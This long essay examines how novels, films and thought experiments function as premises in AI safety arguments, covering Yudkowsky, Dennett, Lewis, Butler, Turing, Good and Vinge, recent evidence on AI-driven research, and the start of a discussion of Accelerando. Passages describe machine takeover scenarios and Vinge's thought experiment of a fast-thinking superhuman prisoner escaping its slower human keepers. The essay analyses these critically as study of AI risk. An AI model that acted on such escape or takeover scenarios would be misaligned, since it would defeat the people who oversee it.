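# How fictional worlds function as premises in AI safety arguments

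## What it means to reason from a fictional world

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Much of that harm, if it happens, will come from systems that nobody has built yet, so researchers, forecasters and company leaders often use invented worlds to think about it. They borrow some of these worlds from novels, films and games, and make up others for written scenarios, role-play exercises and tests that place a model in an imaginary company. Often the invented world is only decoration, but sometimes one of its features becomes a premise, a statement that an argument's conclusion depends on.

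Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, reports a very short argument of that kind in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. One person says, "Suppose we build a very smart AI," and another objects that this led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, the 1984 film about a military computer network that turns on humanity. The objection moves directly from one premise, that a very smart AI starts a nuclear war in the film, to the conclusion that a real one might well do the same. The premise is true of the film, just as it is true of the Sherlock Holmes stories that Holmes lived in Baker Street, but it is much less clear what support it gives the conclusion.

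Fictional evidence is an event in a story that someone treats as if it had happened and could support a general claim. Yudkowsky named this mistake in a 2003 talk, according to the Alignment Forum's entry *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*.

### Five jobs for one film

The same film can be used in an argument in several ways, each of which requires something different of the film. Take a film in which a computer starts a nuclear war. A speaker may cite it only to show that a weapons system could conceivably act against its owners, and a coherent plot is enough for that. Or the speaker may have already argued that automated launch is dangerous, say from the record of false alarms in early-warning systems, and mention the film as an illustration. Without the film, that argument would be less vivid but no weaker. The film may also suggest a hypothesis, as when an engineer watches it, wonders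 whether any real system could launch without a human decision, and investigates.

Two other uses of the film need much more justification. The objector in the exchange above uses it as evidence, treating the war as a case on record. Someone might also use it as a forecast, on the ground that the screenwriters thought hard about the future and got it roughly right. Both uses need a reason to believe that events in the film track events in the world, and the film can't provide one. People rarely say which use they have in mind, and they shift from one to another. A speaker brings in the film as an illustration and, a minute later, is relying on its account of how quickly the war began.

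Arguments about advanced AI tend to rely on stories at the same few points, which have their own vocabulary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, which lasts days to months if it is fast and years to decades if it is slow. A singleton is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-maker at the top that no rival can challenge. An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. A threat model is an account of who or what causes harm, by what means and through which steps. "The machines rise up" is not a threat model because it leaves out the means and the steps, which people are apt to fill in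 from films they remember.

A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could go, written to aid reasoning about it. A stipulation is a feature of an invented world that exists only because its author or designer decided it would. One example is that the film's computer controls nuclear missiles.

### Thought experiments and intuition pumps

Physicists and philosophers often reason from invented cases, so an argument isn't flawed just because its case is invented. Galileo asked his readers to imagine a light stone tied to a heavy one. If heavier bodies fall faster, the light stone should slow the heavy one down. But the pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should also fall faster. This shows, without an experiment, that the theory contradicts itself. The thought experiment works because it relies only on the theory under attack and a little logic.

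Most imagined cases are looser. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called them intuition pumps, short stories built to draw out a particular judgement. Dennett (1996) recalls in *Intuition Pumps* that the term began as a complaint about John Searle's Chinese room. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules to produce Chinese answers that satisfy the people outside. He concluded that a computer could likewise run a program without understanding anything. "They're not arguments, they're stories," Dennett says of intuition pumps. They lead the listener to an "Aha!" instead of a conclusion. Dennett doesn't think this makes them worthless. He counts Plato's cave and Hobbes's state of nature among them, and he likes to make his own.

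Dennett asks for a check on intuition pumps. *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay that collects his remarks on the subject, traces the check to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, whose advice was to treat the story as a device with many settings and "turn all the knobs", changing one feature at a time to see whether the judgement survives. Hofstadter and Dennett found at least five knobs on the Chinese room, including the size of the system, the material it is made of and the speed at which the being inside it works. A man shuffling bits of paper plainly doesn't understand Chinese, but when the description covers the whole system, with a program large enough to hold a conversation, Dennett no longer finds it obvious that nothing in there understands. If changing a feature that shouldn't matter reverses the judgement, then the judgement came from how the storyteller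 chose to set that feature.

The film about the computer does badly on this test. A writer could just as easily have given the computer no missiles, given it a rival of equal strength, or had it wait ten years before acting. Without the missiles, the story no longer supports the judgement that a very smart AI brings nuclear war.

Dennett adds a rule of thumb that a thought experiment is less useful the further it departs from reality. The rule is hard to apply to AI because that distance keeps shrinking. When Searle wrote in 1980, it was bold to assume a program that converses fluently in Chinese, but such programs are now ordinary products.

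### Where an idea comes from and what supports it

A speaker who has learned something from a novel can fairly reply that ideas have to come from somewhere. The standard way to put this comes from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, whose *Experience and Prediction* (1938) separated the context of discovery, which concerns how someone arrives at a hypothesis, from the context of justification, which concerns what supports it. Coming from a dream or a novel doesn't weaken a hypothesis, provided that its support comes from elsewhere.

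*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) tries to list the properties that any general intelligence would need. Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, began with thirty candidates and cut them to twenty-three, keeping a candidate only if at least two independent research traditions supported it. Novels and stories could suggest candidates but did not count as support. For instance, the paper cites Jorge Luis Borges's "The Library of Babel" as an early statement of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols come to mean anything beyond other symbols. The support for that item comes from AI research, anthropology, law and economics.

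This division of labour is clear, but it has one weakness. Bakshi argues for consulting fiction partly because some stories described a problem before any discipline had formalised it. A list of successes is weak evidence without the failures. One reader who commented on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people remember that Jules Verne got the travel time to the Moon about right and that Arthur C. Clarke foresaw geostationary satellites, but forget the space pirates who plot their courses with slide rules. Nobody knows how often fiction gets such things right. A poor success rate only wastes time if stories are used just to propose ideas, but it becomes serious when people start to treat those ideas as findings.

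Behavioural scientists can study some fictional worlds by experiment. Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, recommend that researchers simulate a future technology, put present-day participants into controlled versions of it and measure what they do. Their best-known example, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The method yields real data about how people react, but it can't show how a superintelligence would behave. Even the findings about people are meant to generalise to a world that, as Rahwan and colleagues concede, doesn't exist and may never exist.

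### What is true in a story

A premise can come from a story only if there is a fact about what is true in the story, and no text states everything. Conan Doyle never mentions that Holmes has two kidneys, yet readers would be right to assume it. David Lewis's *Truth in Fiction* (1978) offers an explanation using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. In some of these worlds, someone tells the story as known fact. Whatever holds in the ones among them that differ least from the actual world is true in the story. In a variant, Lewis measures the difference from the world as the author's community believed it to be.

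What is true in a story can depend on whether actual facts or the beliefs of its first readers fill the gaps in the text. In one of Lewis's examples, as Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) recounts it, Holmes solves a killing by concluding that a Russell's viper climbed a rope. Real Russell's vipers can't climb ropes, and Lewis observes that the text never quite confirms Holmes's solution. If actual zoology fills the gaps, Holmes was wrong and the case is still open. If the beliefs of Conan Doyle's first readers fill them, and those readers thought vipers could climb, Holmes was right. Philosophers have since raised many objections to Lewis's account. García-Carpintero reviews them in *Truth in Fiction Reprised* and concludes that the account survives, at least in the form Lewis gave it in 1983.

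On this account, much of what people find in a story is there because they, or the author's contemporaries, already believed it about the world. This matters for arguments about AI. If a novel never mentions its computer copying itself, a reader who says it obviously would have done so is reporting a belief about computers, and citing the novel to support that belief is circular. And if the beliefs of the author's community fill the gaps in a story, a robot story from the 1940s includes that period's assumptions about machines, even those nobody thought to write down.

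In the *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (1983), Lewis described how fiction could serve truth. He found it hard to tell whether a beggar could be dignified, and thought a story about one would prove it possible if the author worked it out fully enough. He considered another use of fiction more important. People with some experience of the world have plenty of unused evidence, because the proposition it supports has never occurred to them. A story in which the proposition is plainly true leads them to ask whether it is also true outside the story, and sometimes "to ask the question is to know the answer". A story can even supply a word that people then find they need, as Lewis says happened with "schlemiel", which came from a character of that name.

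Lewis also listed ways that reasoning from fiction can go wrong. The author may be mistaken or lying. An inconsistent story can persuade readers that something impossible is possible, because each part makes sense and nobody checks that the parts fit together. And readers whose stored-up evidence is misleading will believe a falsehood as soon as somebody states it. The benefit Lewis valued most works the same way, except that the evidence is sound and the belief is true, and readers can't feel the difference. They need evidence from outside the story to tell the two cases apart, and Lewis recognised this when he wrote that fiction cannot replace such evidence.

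### Yudkowsky's case against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky begins his essay by conceding that nobody who mentions a film claims it is true, and asks where the error lies. He also grants that science fiction writers try to picture the future, but argues that they are storytellers first, and that correcting for the obvious distortions of storytelling doesn't turn a story into an analysis.

One reason is that stories don't assign probabilities to events. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a parody in which the hero, boarding an alien ship, holds a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. This is unreadable, so a novelist must put one object in the hero's hand. Characters may be ignorant, but their author can't leave the matter open, and every uncertainty about the future becomes a definite detail. A story's title can then make many such details look like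 a single idea to accept or reject whole. "*The Matrix*", for example, covers dozens of separate assumptions about what machines want, what they can do and what use they have for people.

The damage is greatest, on his account, at the very start of an inquiry, when people settle what to ask. If the first question is whether AIs will keep humans in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, the asker has already jumped to what Yudkowsky calls a 100-bit proposition. The unit needs some explanation. An observation carries one bit of evidence for a claim if it is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, and each bit doubles the odds. A 100-bit proposition starts at odds of 2^-100, or one to roughly 10^30. Now add 98 bits of evidence:

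2^-100 × 2^98 = 2^-2, which is odds of 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%.

Six more bits bring the odds to 2^4, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 94%. So of the 104 bits needed to become fairly sure, 98 are needed just to make the proposition worth asking about. Someone who gets the question from a film hasn't gathered those 98 bits, but feels as though only the last six remain.

A question borrowed from fiction also keeps people from asking others. *The Matrix* prompts viewers to ask which of two armies will win, but not to consider that there are many possible designs for an artificial mind, or that the outcome may depend heavily on how the first systems start out. Yudkowsky complains that journalists would ask him whether the future would be like *2001* or like *A.I.*, as if those were the only options. He thinks viewers don't take such films as predictions but still reason from them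 as if the events had happened on some distant planet. He admits that he once defended a character of the novelist Vernor Vinge's as "crippled" before he noticed that the character didn't exist. He could properly have cited Vinge's decision to write the character that way, which is weak evidence of what Vinge expected, since novelists have other reasons for their choices.

The logical part of the argument seems right, but the 100 bits are an illustration, and the figure depends on how much of the film's detail the question includes. "Will humans lose control of AI?" is far less specific than the proposition about capsules, and a person can start from the film and then drop its details from the question. The psychological part rests on anecdote. Another commenter on the essay pointed out that Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how often people make this mistake or how much harm it does them.

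Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, had already described a related bias, and Yudkowsky quotes him on it. If people's sense of which futures are realistic comes partly from films and novels, they will overrate the futures that make good stories. Bostrom asks when anyone last saw a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and with no successor. That may be much more probable than a war in which human heroes beat back robot warriors, but it would be dull to watch. He advises moving some belief from the dramatic possibilities to the boring ones, and notes that this might raise the estimated risk of extinction overall. Changing the details of a single film does not correct this bias, because the bias lies in which films exist. Bostrom, too, presents fiction's influence as a supposition and does not measure it.

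### The price of detail

Adding a detail to a story can lower the probability that the whole story comes true, but never raise it. This follows from the conjunction rule, which says that the probability of A and B both happening can't exceed the probability of A happening. If a story has ten steps, each 90% likely given that the earlier ones have happened, the probability of the whole story is 0.9^10, or about 35%. At 80% a step, it is about 11%. A reader who finds every step plausible may still feel that the ending is much more likely than that.

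The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether professionals recognize that adding an event to a scenario cannot make it more probable. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts in industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and that the two powers would completely suspend relations. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% up to 50% or more. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the invasion and suspension together. A second pair of questions produced a smaller gap, with 0.22% for a 30% fall in American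 oil consumption and 0.36% for the same fall along with a dramatic rise in prices.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual broke the rule. But the two averages can't both be right, and it isn't obvious which is wrong. Perhaps the mention of Poland reminded people of a real route to a rupture that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% was the worse estimate. This would be an example of Lewis's unused evidence, and a point in favour of stories. But a forecaster who learns something this way should raise the estimate for a rupture by any route, and keep the estimate for the Polish route below it. Judging by the averages, people don't do this unprompted.

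A better reply to the arithmetic is that scenario writers never meant the whole story to come true. A detailed story may stand for a large class of outcomes, and the class can be likely even when each member is unlikely. If two hundred mutually exclusive stories each have a probability of 0.3%, and all of them end with humans out of power, together they give that ending a probability of 60%. Tversky and Kahneman themselves warned that scenarios make people favour a single chain of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. If so, a vivid story might even lead readers to underrate the danger it describes. Also, not every detail in a story is a step in the argument. If the argument needs only three of the ten steps above, at 90% each, the probability of all three is 73%.

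I think of no way to make this reply work from the story alone, however.

 

Someone has to describe the class, and give a reason to think that it is large.

### What readers say in defence of fiction

Several people who commented on Yudkowsky's essay defended science fiction. One argued that people who never read it are the most likely to imagine the future as the present with superficial changes, while someone who has read about many different futures at least knows that the present need not continue. This is plausible, though nobody in the discussion offered data, but it applies to people who read widely and much less to someone with only one film in mind.

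Another commenter compared a reference to a film with lossy compression, which shrinks a picture file by discarding some of the picture. Asking whether someone has seen *The Matrix* takes seconds, far less time than explaining from scratch that people might be living in a simulated world. But the reference also adds noise, because the listener thinks of parts of the film that the speaker didn't mean. The commenter had underestimated this noise before reading the essay and resolved to be more careful.

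A third defence comes from the writer Wei Dai's notion of fictional insight. As *Learning from counterfactuals* summarises it, a story can expose readers to an idea or a pattern of thought that they hadn't considered. This is close to what Lewis had in mind, and it fits within Reichenbach's context of discovery. None of these defences requires treating fictional events as real.

### Four questions for any borrowed world

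The same four questions can sort out a novel, a war game or an invented company in a test.

1. What does the argument take from the story? It may be a speed, a motive, a balance of power or only a name. "It's like the film" is too vague to assess, and a precise answer often shows that the borrowed part is small.

2. Does the argument stand without it? If it does, the story was an illustration, and faults in the story don't count against the argument. If it collapses, the story was serving as evidence or as a forecast.

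3. Which features are there for the sake of the plot or, in a game, for the sake of play? Heroes need a chance of winning, and players need decisions to make. A premise that rests on a feature of this kind has inherited a stipulation whose author had no forecast in mind.

4. What evidence from outside the story bears on the step? It could be an experiment, a historical record or a calculation. Where there is none, the step is still a hypothesis, however many people have seen the film.

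## From Erewhon to Vernor Vinge: the stories behind the intelligence explosion

The claim that machines will one day surpass people and rule them is older than the electronic computer. Samuel Butler made it in a newspaper in 1863, and Alan Turing, the statistician I. J. Good and the novelist Vernor Vinge each made a version of it in the twentieth century. All four had in mind a story they had written or read, but they differed a good deal in how much of their argument depended on it.

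### Butler's evolving machines

Butler was twenty-seven and running a sheep farm in New Zealand when *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the name "Cellarius". Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* was less than four years old, and Butler applied its reasoning to tools. He argued that machines vary as animals do, and that people keep and improve the useful ones, so usefulness to humans plays the role of natural selection. Machines had developed this way from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of the day, in a tiny fraction of the time that animals need to change. People were also giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, and Butler expected this power to become for machines what intellect had been for humans. If the trend continued long enough, he thought, humans would become "the inferior race".

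In the takeover Butler describes, machines come to rule without a revolt because people spend their lives tending them and can no longer do without them. He expects humans to become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and to be treated kindly because machines will still need people to fuel them, repair them and build new ones. He closes by calling for the destruction of every machine. He treats the objection that this is impossible as an admission that human servitude has already begun.

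Butler's letter doesn't describe an intelligence explosion, though a modern reader is likely to read one into it. An intelligence explosion requires machines that design cleverer machines, and the letter has none. Butler notes that machinery already helps to make machinery, but he leaves the breeding to humans, apart from a joke about a fertile union between two steam engines. His only indication of how fast the change will happen is "in the course of ages".

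Butler reworked the idea in *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a traveller who crosses a mountain range and finds a country without modern machinery. The Erewhonians once had better machines than Victorian England. About four centuries before the traveller arrives, a professor wrote a treatise that convinced readers that machines would supplant humanity. After a civil war, the Erewhonians banned further invention and destroyed every machine that had been in use for less than 271 years. They settled on that cutoff by bargaining.

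The treatise, *The Book of the Machines*, takes up three chapters and improves on the 1863 letter. The professor argues that machines have little consciousness now, but so do molluscs, and machines are changing much faster than molluscs ever did. He rejects the objection that machines can't reproduce without human help, since red clover can't reproduce without the bumblebee. A rival Erewhonian author replies that machines are only extra limbs, which people can put down after use.

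In *Erewhon*, the machine takeover is only a prediction, made in a book within the novel. In the plot, people read it, become frightened and get rid of the machines.

### How much of it was a joke

Some reviewers took the machine chapters as mockery of Darwin. Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin on 11 May 1872. He called the takeover theory "obviously absurd" and said he had developed it "for mere fun", then put it in the novel to show how easily ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was Bishop Joseph Butler, whose *Analogy of Religion* (1736) defended Christian revelation by its likeness to the course of nature. Samuel Butler did not name that book in the *Preface to Second Edition*, referring only to "the specious misuse of analogy".

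Butler had a motive to play the theory down, since he admired Darwin and was afraid he had offended him. But in 1865 he had also published a piece in the same newspaper that argued the opposite, treating machines as human limbs. He seems to have been trying out arguments more than giving a warning.

This doesn't settle whether the argument is good, because someone can make a sound argument as a joke. But it matters to anyone who cites Butler as a Victorian who looked at steam engines and foresaw the danger, because by his own account he did not.

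The remaining reasoning depends on an analogy between machines and species, which is weakest where Butler most needs it. Natural selection favours animals that leave descendants, whether or not this suits anyone else. People select machines, as Butler says, for their usefulness to people. That kind of selection produced the sheepdog, and it isn't obvious why it should produce machines that rule people. Butler's point about dependence is the best answer, because a machine can be useful to each buyer and still leave buyers as a group unable to give it up.

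### Turing's last sentence

Alan Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio programme, is mostly about how to educate a machine. The machine would record its choices and their results. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would teach it, using one key that stood for pleasure and another for pain. Only the last paragraph is about what would follow if such machines were possible. Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he concluded, in the way mentioned in *Erewhon*.

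Turing's reasons all come before the "therefore", and they are just as strong if the listener has never heard of Butler. He showed this in another BBC talk that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, by giving a similar warning without mentioning the novel. He said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, and he expected this danger, if it came at all, within the next millennium.

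Turing's reasons support the claim that machines would become cleverer than people, but he doesn't say how they would then take control. Clever advisers don't automatically rule the people they advise. His reference to *Erewhon* stands in for the missing explanation. Listeners who know the novel will probably assume that people come to depend on the machines, and others will borrow an explanation from a robot story they read recently.

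So the novel helps readers picture the scenario. Butler's reasoning about dependence on machines could also give them a reason to believe it, but that reasoning would be just as persuasive in a pamphlet. The plot would be awkward to cite as evidence, since the humans in it win.

### Good's argument, with the missing steps put in

I. J. Good had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker. Most of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, is about how brains might store meaning, and he guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The argument that made the paper famous takes up a few sentences. Laid out in full, it needs more steps than he wrote down:

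1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, then it could design a machine better than itself, provided that a better one is possible.
5. It would actually do so, and so would its successors.
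6. The improvements would be large enough, and come quickly enough, for the process to run away.
7. So the first ultraintelligent machine would set off an intelligence explosion and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good states the definition, the remark about design and the conclusion, which he says would "unquestionably" follow. A critic would question steps 4 to 6.

The trouble with step 6 shows up in a small calculation. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor that is better by 10% of the first machine's ability, on some agreed scale, and that every later gain is half the size of the one before. The total gain is

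10% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 20%,

and no number of generations will get past it. Now suppose that each gain is 1.2 times the one before. After ten generations the total is

10% × (1.2^10 − 1) / (1.2 − 1), or about 260%,

and it goes on growing without limit. In both cases every machine designs a better machine, exactly as Good says, but only the second is an explosion. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, calls the assumption that rules out the first case a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Nothing in the definition of an ultraintelligent machine guarantees it.

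After stating the argument, Good finds it curious that people so seldom make the point outside science fiction, and adds, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." He credits fiction with making the point early but doesn't use any story as support. He had already made the argument without mentioning stories in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). There he wrote that a good enough machine could design an even better one and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. Whether it led to Utopia or to extermination, he said, would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

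The 1965 paper uses one story in its reasoning, as an objection. Good recalls a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better machine because it doesn't want to lose its job. If real machines behaved like that, step 5 would fail. He replies that even an egotistical machine could avoid this problem by acquiring new equipment and improving itself gradually, until nobody would recognise it.

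The story is useful here even if nobody believes it, because it suggested a possibility that a reader of the argument alone might miss. Good answered it with a reason, though not a conclusive one. A machine that fears a successor with different aims has much the same reason to fear an upgrade that changes its own aims, and an upgrade that leaves it "improved out of all recognition" could do that.

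Good's timing was wrong. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

### Vinge's opaque wall

Vernor Vinge wrote science fiction and taught mathematics and computer science. In *Technological Singularity*, first presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) gave Good's intelligence explosion the name that stuck, the Singularity. The Singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and the old ways of understanding the future stop working. Vinge quoted Good's paragraph at length but replaced its two sentences about science fiction with an ellipsis. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

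Part of his case comes from his own trade. Writers of "hard" science fiction try to say specifically what technology may do, and he reports that they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place superhuman minds millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations led to the unknowable in the near future. Even an interplanetary empire, let alone a galactic one, now seemed to belong to beings that no human could write about. Vinge expected people in other creative fields to run into the same problem, and he counted it among the symptoms of an approaching Singularity.

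The evidence here is that writers couldn't write the story, whereas the usual argument from fiction relies on events in a story.

A novelist can't work out line by line what a far cleverer mind would say, because anyone who could do that would be just as clever. But a forecast doesn't need that much detail. A club player facing a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can be very confident about who will win. A forecaster can therefore predict the result without knowing any of the moves that a novel about the game would need. Fiction can also be easier than forecasting. Any competent thriller writer can produce a convincing account of an election ten years away, even though nobody can predict the result. Vinge himself makes forecasts about the world after superhuman minds appear. He thinks that humans might die out, and that a posthuman world would still have uses for minds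 of roughly human ability, some of them doing nothing but signal processing.

Another explanation for the wall is that the writers already expected superhuman machines. A writer who expects them within thirty years will have trouble setting a story a hundred years ahead, while a writer who doesn't expect them won't have that problem. The writers who reported a wall got their belief from the same hardware trends and conversations as Vinge, so they would have reported it whether or not such machines were really coming. Because their reports were about equally likely either way, they must be almost no evidence that the machines were coming. The wall also didn't stop every writer. Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* later followed a family through the transition, at a much slower pace.

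### The arguments that don't need a novelist

Most of Vinge's case does not depend on the wall. He argues from the steady growth of computer hardware and, unusually for this literature, describes what he would expect to see if he were wrong. If single neurons compute far more than most people thought, the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by as much as ten orders of magnitude. In that case, he would expect hardware progress to begin leveling off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it, and nothing would ever "wake up".

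Vinge uses speed of thought to argue against the engineer Eric Drexler, who held that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. He asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. One hour for the masters would be 114 years for the prisoner. Vinge says there is little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out over years of the prisoner's own time.

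The prisoner is an intuition pump, and changing its details can weaken the intuition. If the prisoner thinks only twice as fast, most of the advantage disappears. If the prisoner still thinks a million times faster but gets only one yes-or-no answer from outside each week, centuries of thought are of little use, because most escape plans depend on knowing what is behind the door. Vinge himself changes the kind of mind. He imagines a dog's mind running at very high speed and doubts that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. His escape argument therefore concerns what he calls "weak superhumanity", but he cares more about the strong kind, which he admits is hard to describe. The prisoner does support the modest point that a large speed advantage gives a prisoner much more time to think during a guard's brief lapse.

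Vinge's argument about competition concerns governments and companies, not an imaginary prisoner. He writes that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that forbidding it only ensures that someone else gets it first. This claim can be compared with history, and the record is mixed. Most countries have kept to the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. No one has credibly shown that they have cloned a human baby, although there was never as much money to be made from cloning as from automation.

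*Erewhon* doesn't contradict Vinge's argument, which is about societies whose rivals keep their machines. A whole country in the novel gives up its machines and does without them for centuries, but it never faces such a rival because Butler put it behind a mountain range that keeps the rest of the world out.

### A sudden takeoff in a galaxy with zones

In his own fiction, Vinge got around the difficulty of writing about superintelligence by changing the laws of physics. The galaxy of *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) is divided into zones that place different limits on thought and technology. In the Unthinking Depths around the core, even human-level thought fails. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and no machine gets far beyond human intelligence. The Beyond, further out, allows faster ships and smarter automation. The Transcend lies past that and is home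 to godlike minds called Powers. Because superintelligence is mostly confined to the outer zones, characters of ordinary intelligence can still have adventures in a universe full of it.

The disaster begins when human researchers set up a laboratory at the bottom of the Transcend to open an archive that has lain dormant for billions of years. They follow the recipes in it, and something in the archive uses their equipment to wake up. The researchers think they are studying a program, but it quickly becomes a Power, the Blight, which takes over whole civilisations in the Beyond and kills another Power.

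The Blight's rise is a memorable fast takeoff, but it has almost nothing to do with Good's argument. The Blight is an ancient mind, complete long before the story opens, and it lacks only hardware and a place where physics allows it to run. Its takeoff is fast because it is being restored, like a backup, rather than starting near human level and designing one better machine after another.

The rest of the imbalance comes from the zones. They limit how intelligent the inhabitants of the Beyond can be, and so how well they can defend themselves. Without that limit, those civilisations could have had Powers of their own, and the Blight might have been surrounded by equals. Vinge also stipulates the rescue, in which a countermeasure from the same archive pushes the Slow Zone outwards and strands the Blight inside it.

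The closest real counterpart to the archive is a trained model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Training a leading model takes months, but anyone who obtains the weights and enough computers can have copies running within hours. That is a good reason to worry about theft or escape. But the speed of copying doesn't indicate how long it takes to research a better model, which is what people arguing about takeoff usually want to know.

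### Defending a man who never existed

The character that Yudkowsky caught himself defending comes from another of Vinge's novels, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). It is a murder mystery about people who jump forward through time inside stasis fields and emerge to find that the rest of humanity has vanished, possibly into a Singularity. One of them, Tunç Blumenthal, left later than the others and so had the most advanced technology. In a discussion of the intelligence explosion, someone said that Vinge didn't seem to expect brain-computer interfaces to raise intelligence much, and cited as evidence that Blumenthal didn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware.

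His reply described the plot accurately, which is probably why the mistake was hard to notice. Both speakers could have kept citing chapters for some time without saying anything about brain-computer interfaces.

Blumenthal is a poor guide even to Vinge's opinions. In the 1993 essay, seven years after the novel, Vinge lists intimate human-computer interfaces among the possible routes to superhuman intelligence. He calls the amplification of human intelligence, which includes such interfaces, "a much easier road" than pure AI. He may have changed his mind in between, or he may have weakened Blumenthal because a nearly omnipotent character would end a murder mystery too quickly.

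### What AI now does in AI research

For decades, little besides Good's own definition supported his central premise that machines could take over the design of better machines. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, reported that attempts to build a program that could learn and improve itself indefinitely had failed consistently for half a century. Critics called the hope that one would succeed "the bootstrap fallacy".

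In May 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which Gemini language models write programs, an automatic test scores them, and the models revise the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a way to do one of the calculations in Gemini's training 23% faster, which shortened the training as a whole by 1%. An AI had improved the process that produces its successors, which is Good's loop on a very small scale. At 1% a round, halving the training time would take about seventy rounds.

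Another result from 2025 pointed the other way. In a randomised trial by METR, which measures what AI systems can do, 16 experienced programmers worked through 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19% longer when they were allowed to use the AI tools of early 2025, but afterwards believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have since improved so much that the 19% figure is out of date, but the gap between the programmers' estimates and METR's measurements is still a reason for caution when researchers estimate their own speed-up.

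As of late 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. It often finishes software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The claim that machines can do a substantial part of the work of designing machines can therefore now rest on evidence rather than on a novel or a definition.

It is much less clear that the gains compound as step 6 requires. Even if AI does most of the work, the rest can limit the speed-up. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people do the other 10% at their old pace, research goes only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times faster. Many experiments also have to wait for computing power, however quickly someone thinks of them.

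Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to estimate the returns in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If doubling the research effort that goes into AI software more than doubles the software's efficiency, AI that does the research can keep speeding itself up even with a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency less than doubles, each round brings a smaller gain than the last, as in the sum that stopped at 20%. Eth and Davidson conclude from past rates of progress that the returns could well be high enough, and that a shortage of computing power for experiments probably wouldn't prevent the acceleration. But the supply of chips grew along with the number of researchers throughout the period they draw on, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the progress. Fast-takeoff scenarios such as *AI 2027* depend heavily on how high the returns are.

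## Accelerando as a model of a slow takeoff

If the returns to AI research turn out to be lower, takeoff could be slow, giving many companies, governments and AI systems years or decades to compete and adjust to one another. In 2025 a blogger on LessWrong, an online forum for discussing AI risk, complained that people who expect a slow takeoff rarely picture how it ends. The blogger wanted somebody to write a detailed forecast, and in the meantime offered Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando* (2005). The post, *Accelerando as a “Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff” Story*, consists mostly of extracts from the book.

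### The novel, decade by decade

*Accelerando* follows three generations of a family, beginning with Manfred Macx, who gives away business ideas for a living and travels with a robot cat, Aineko. Between scenes, Stross inserts short bulletins on the state of the solar system, in which he reports computing power in MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

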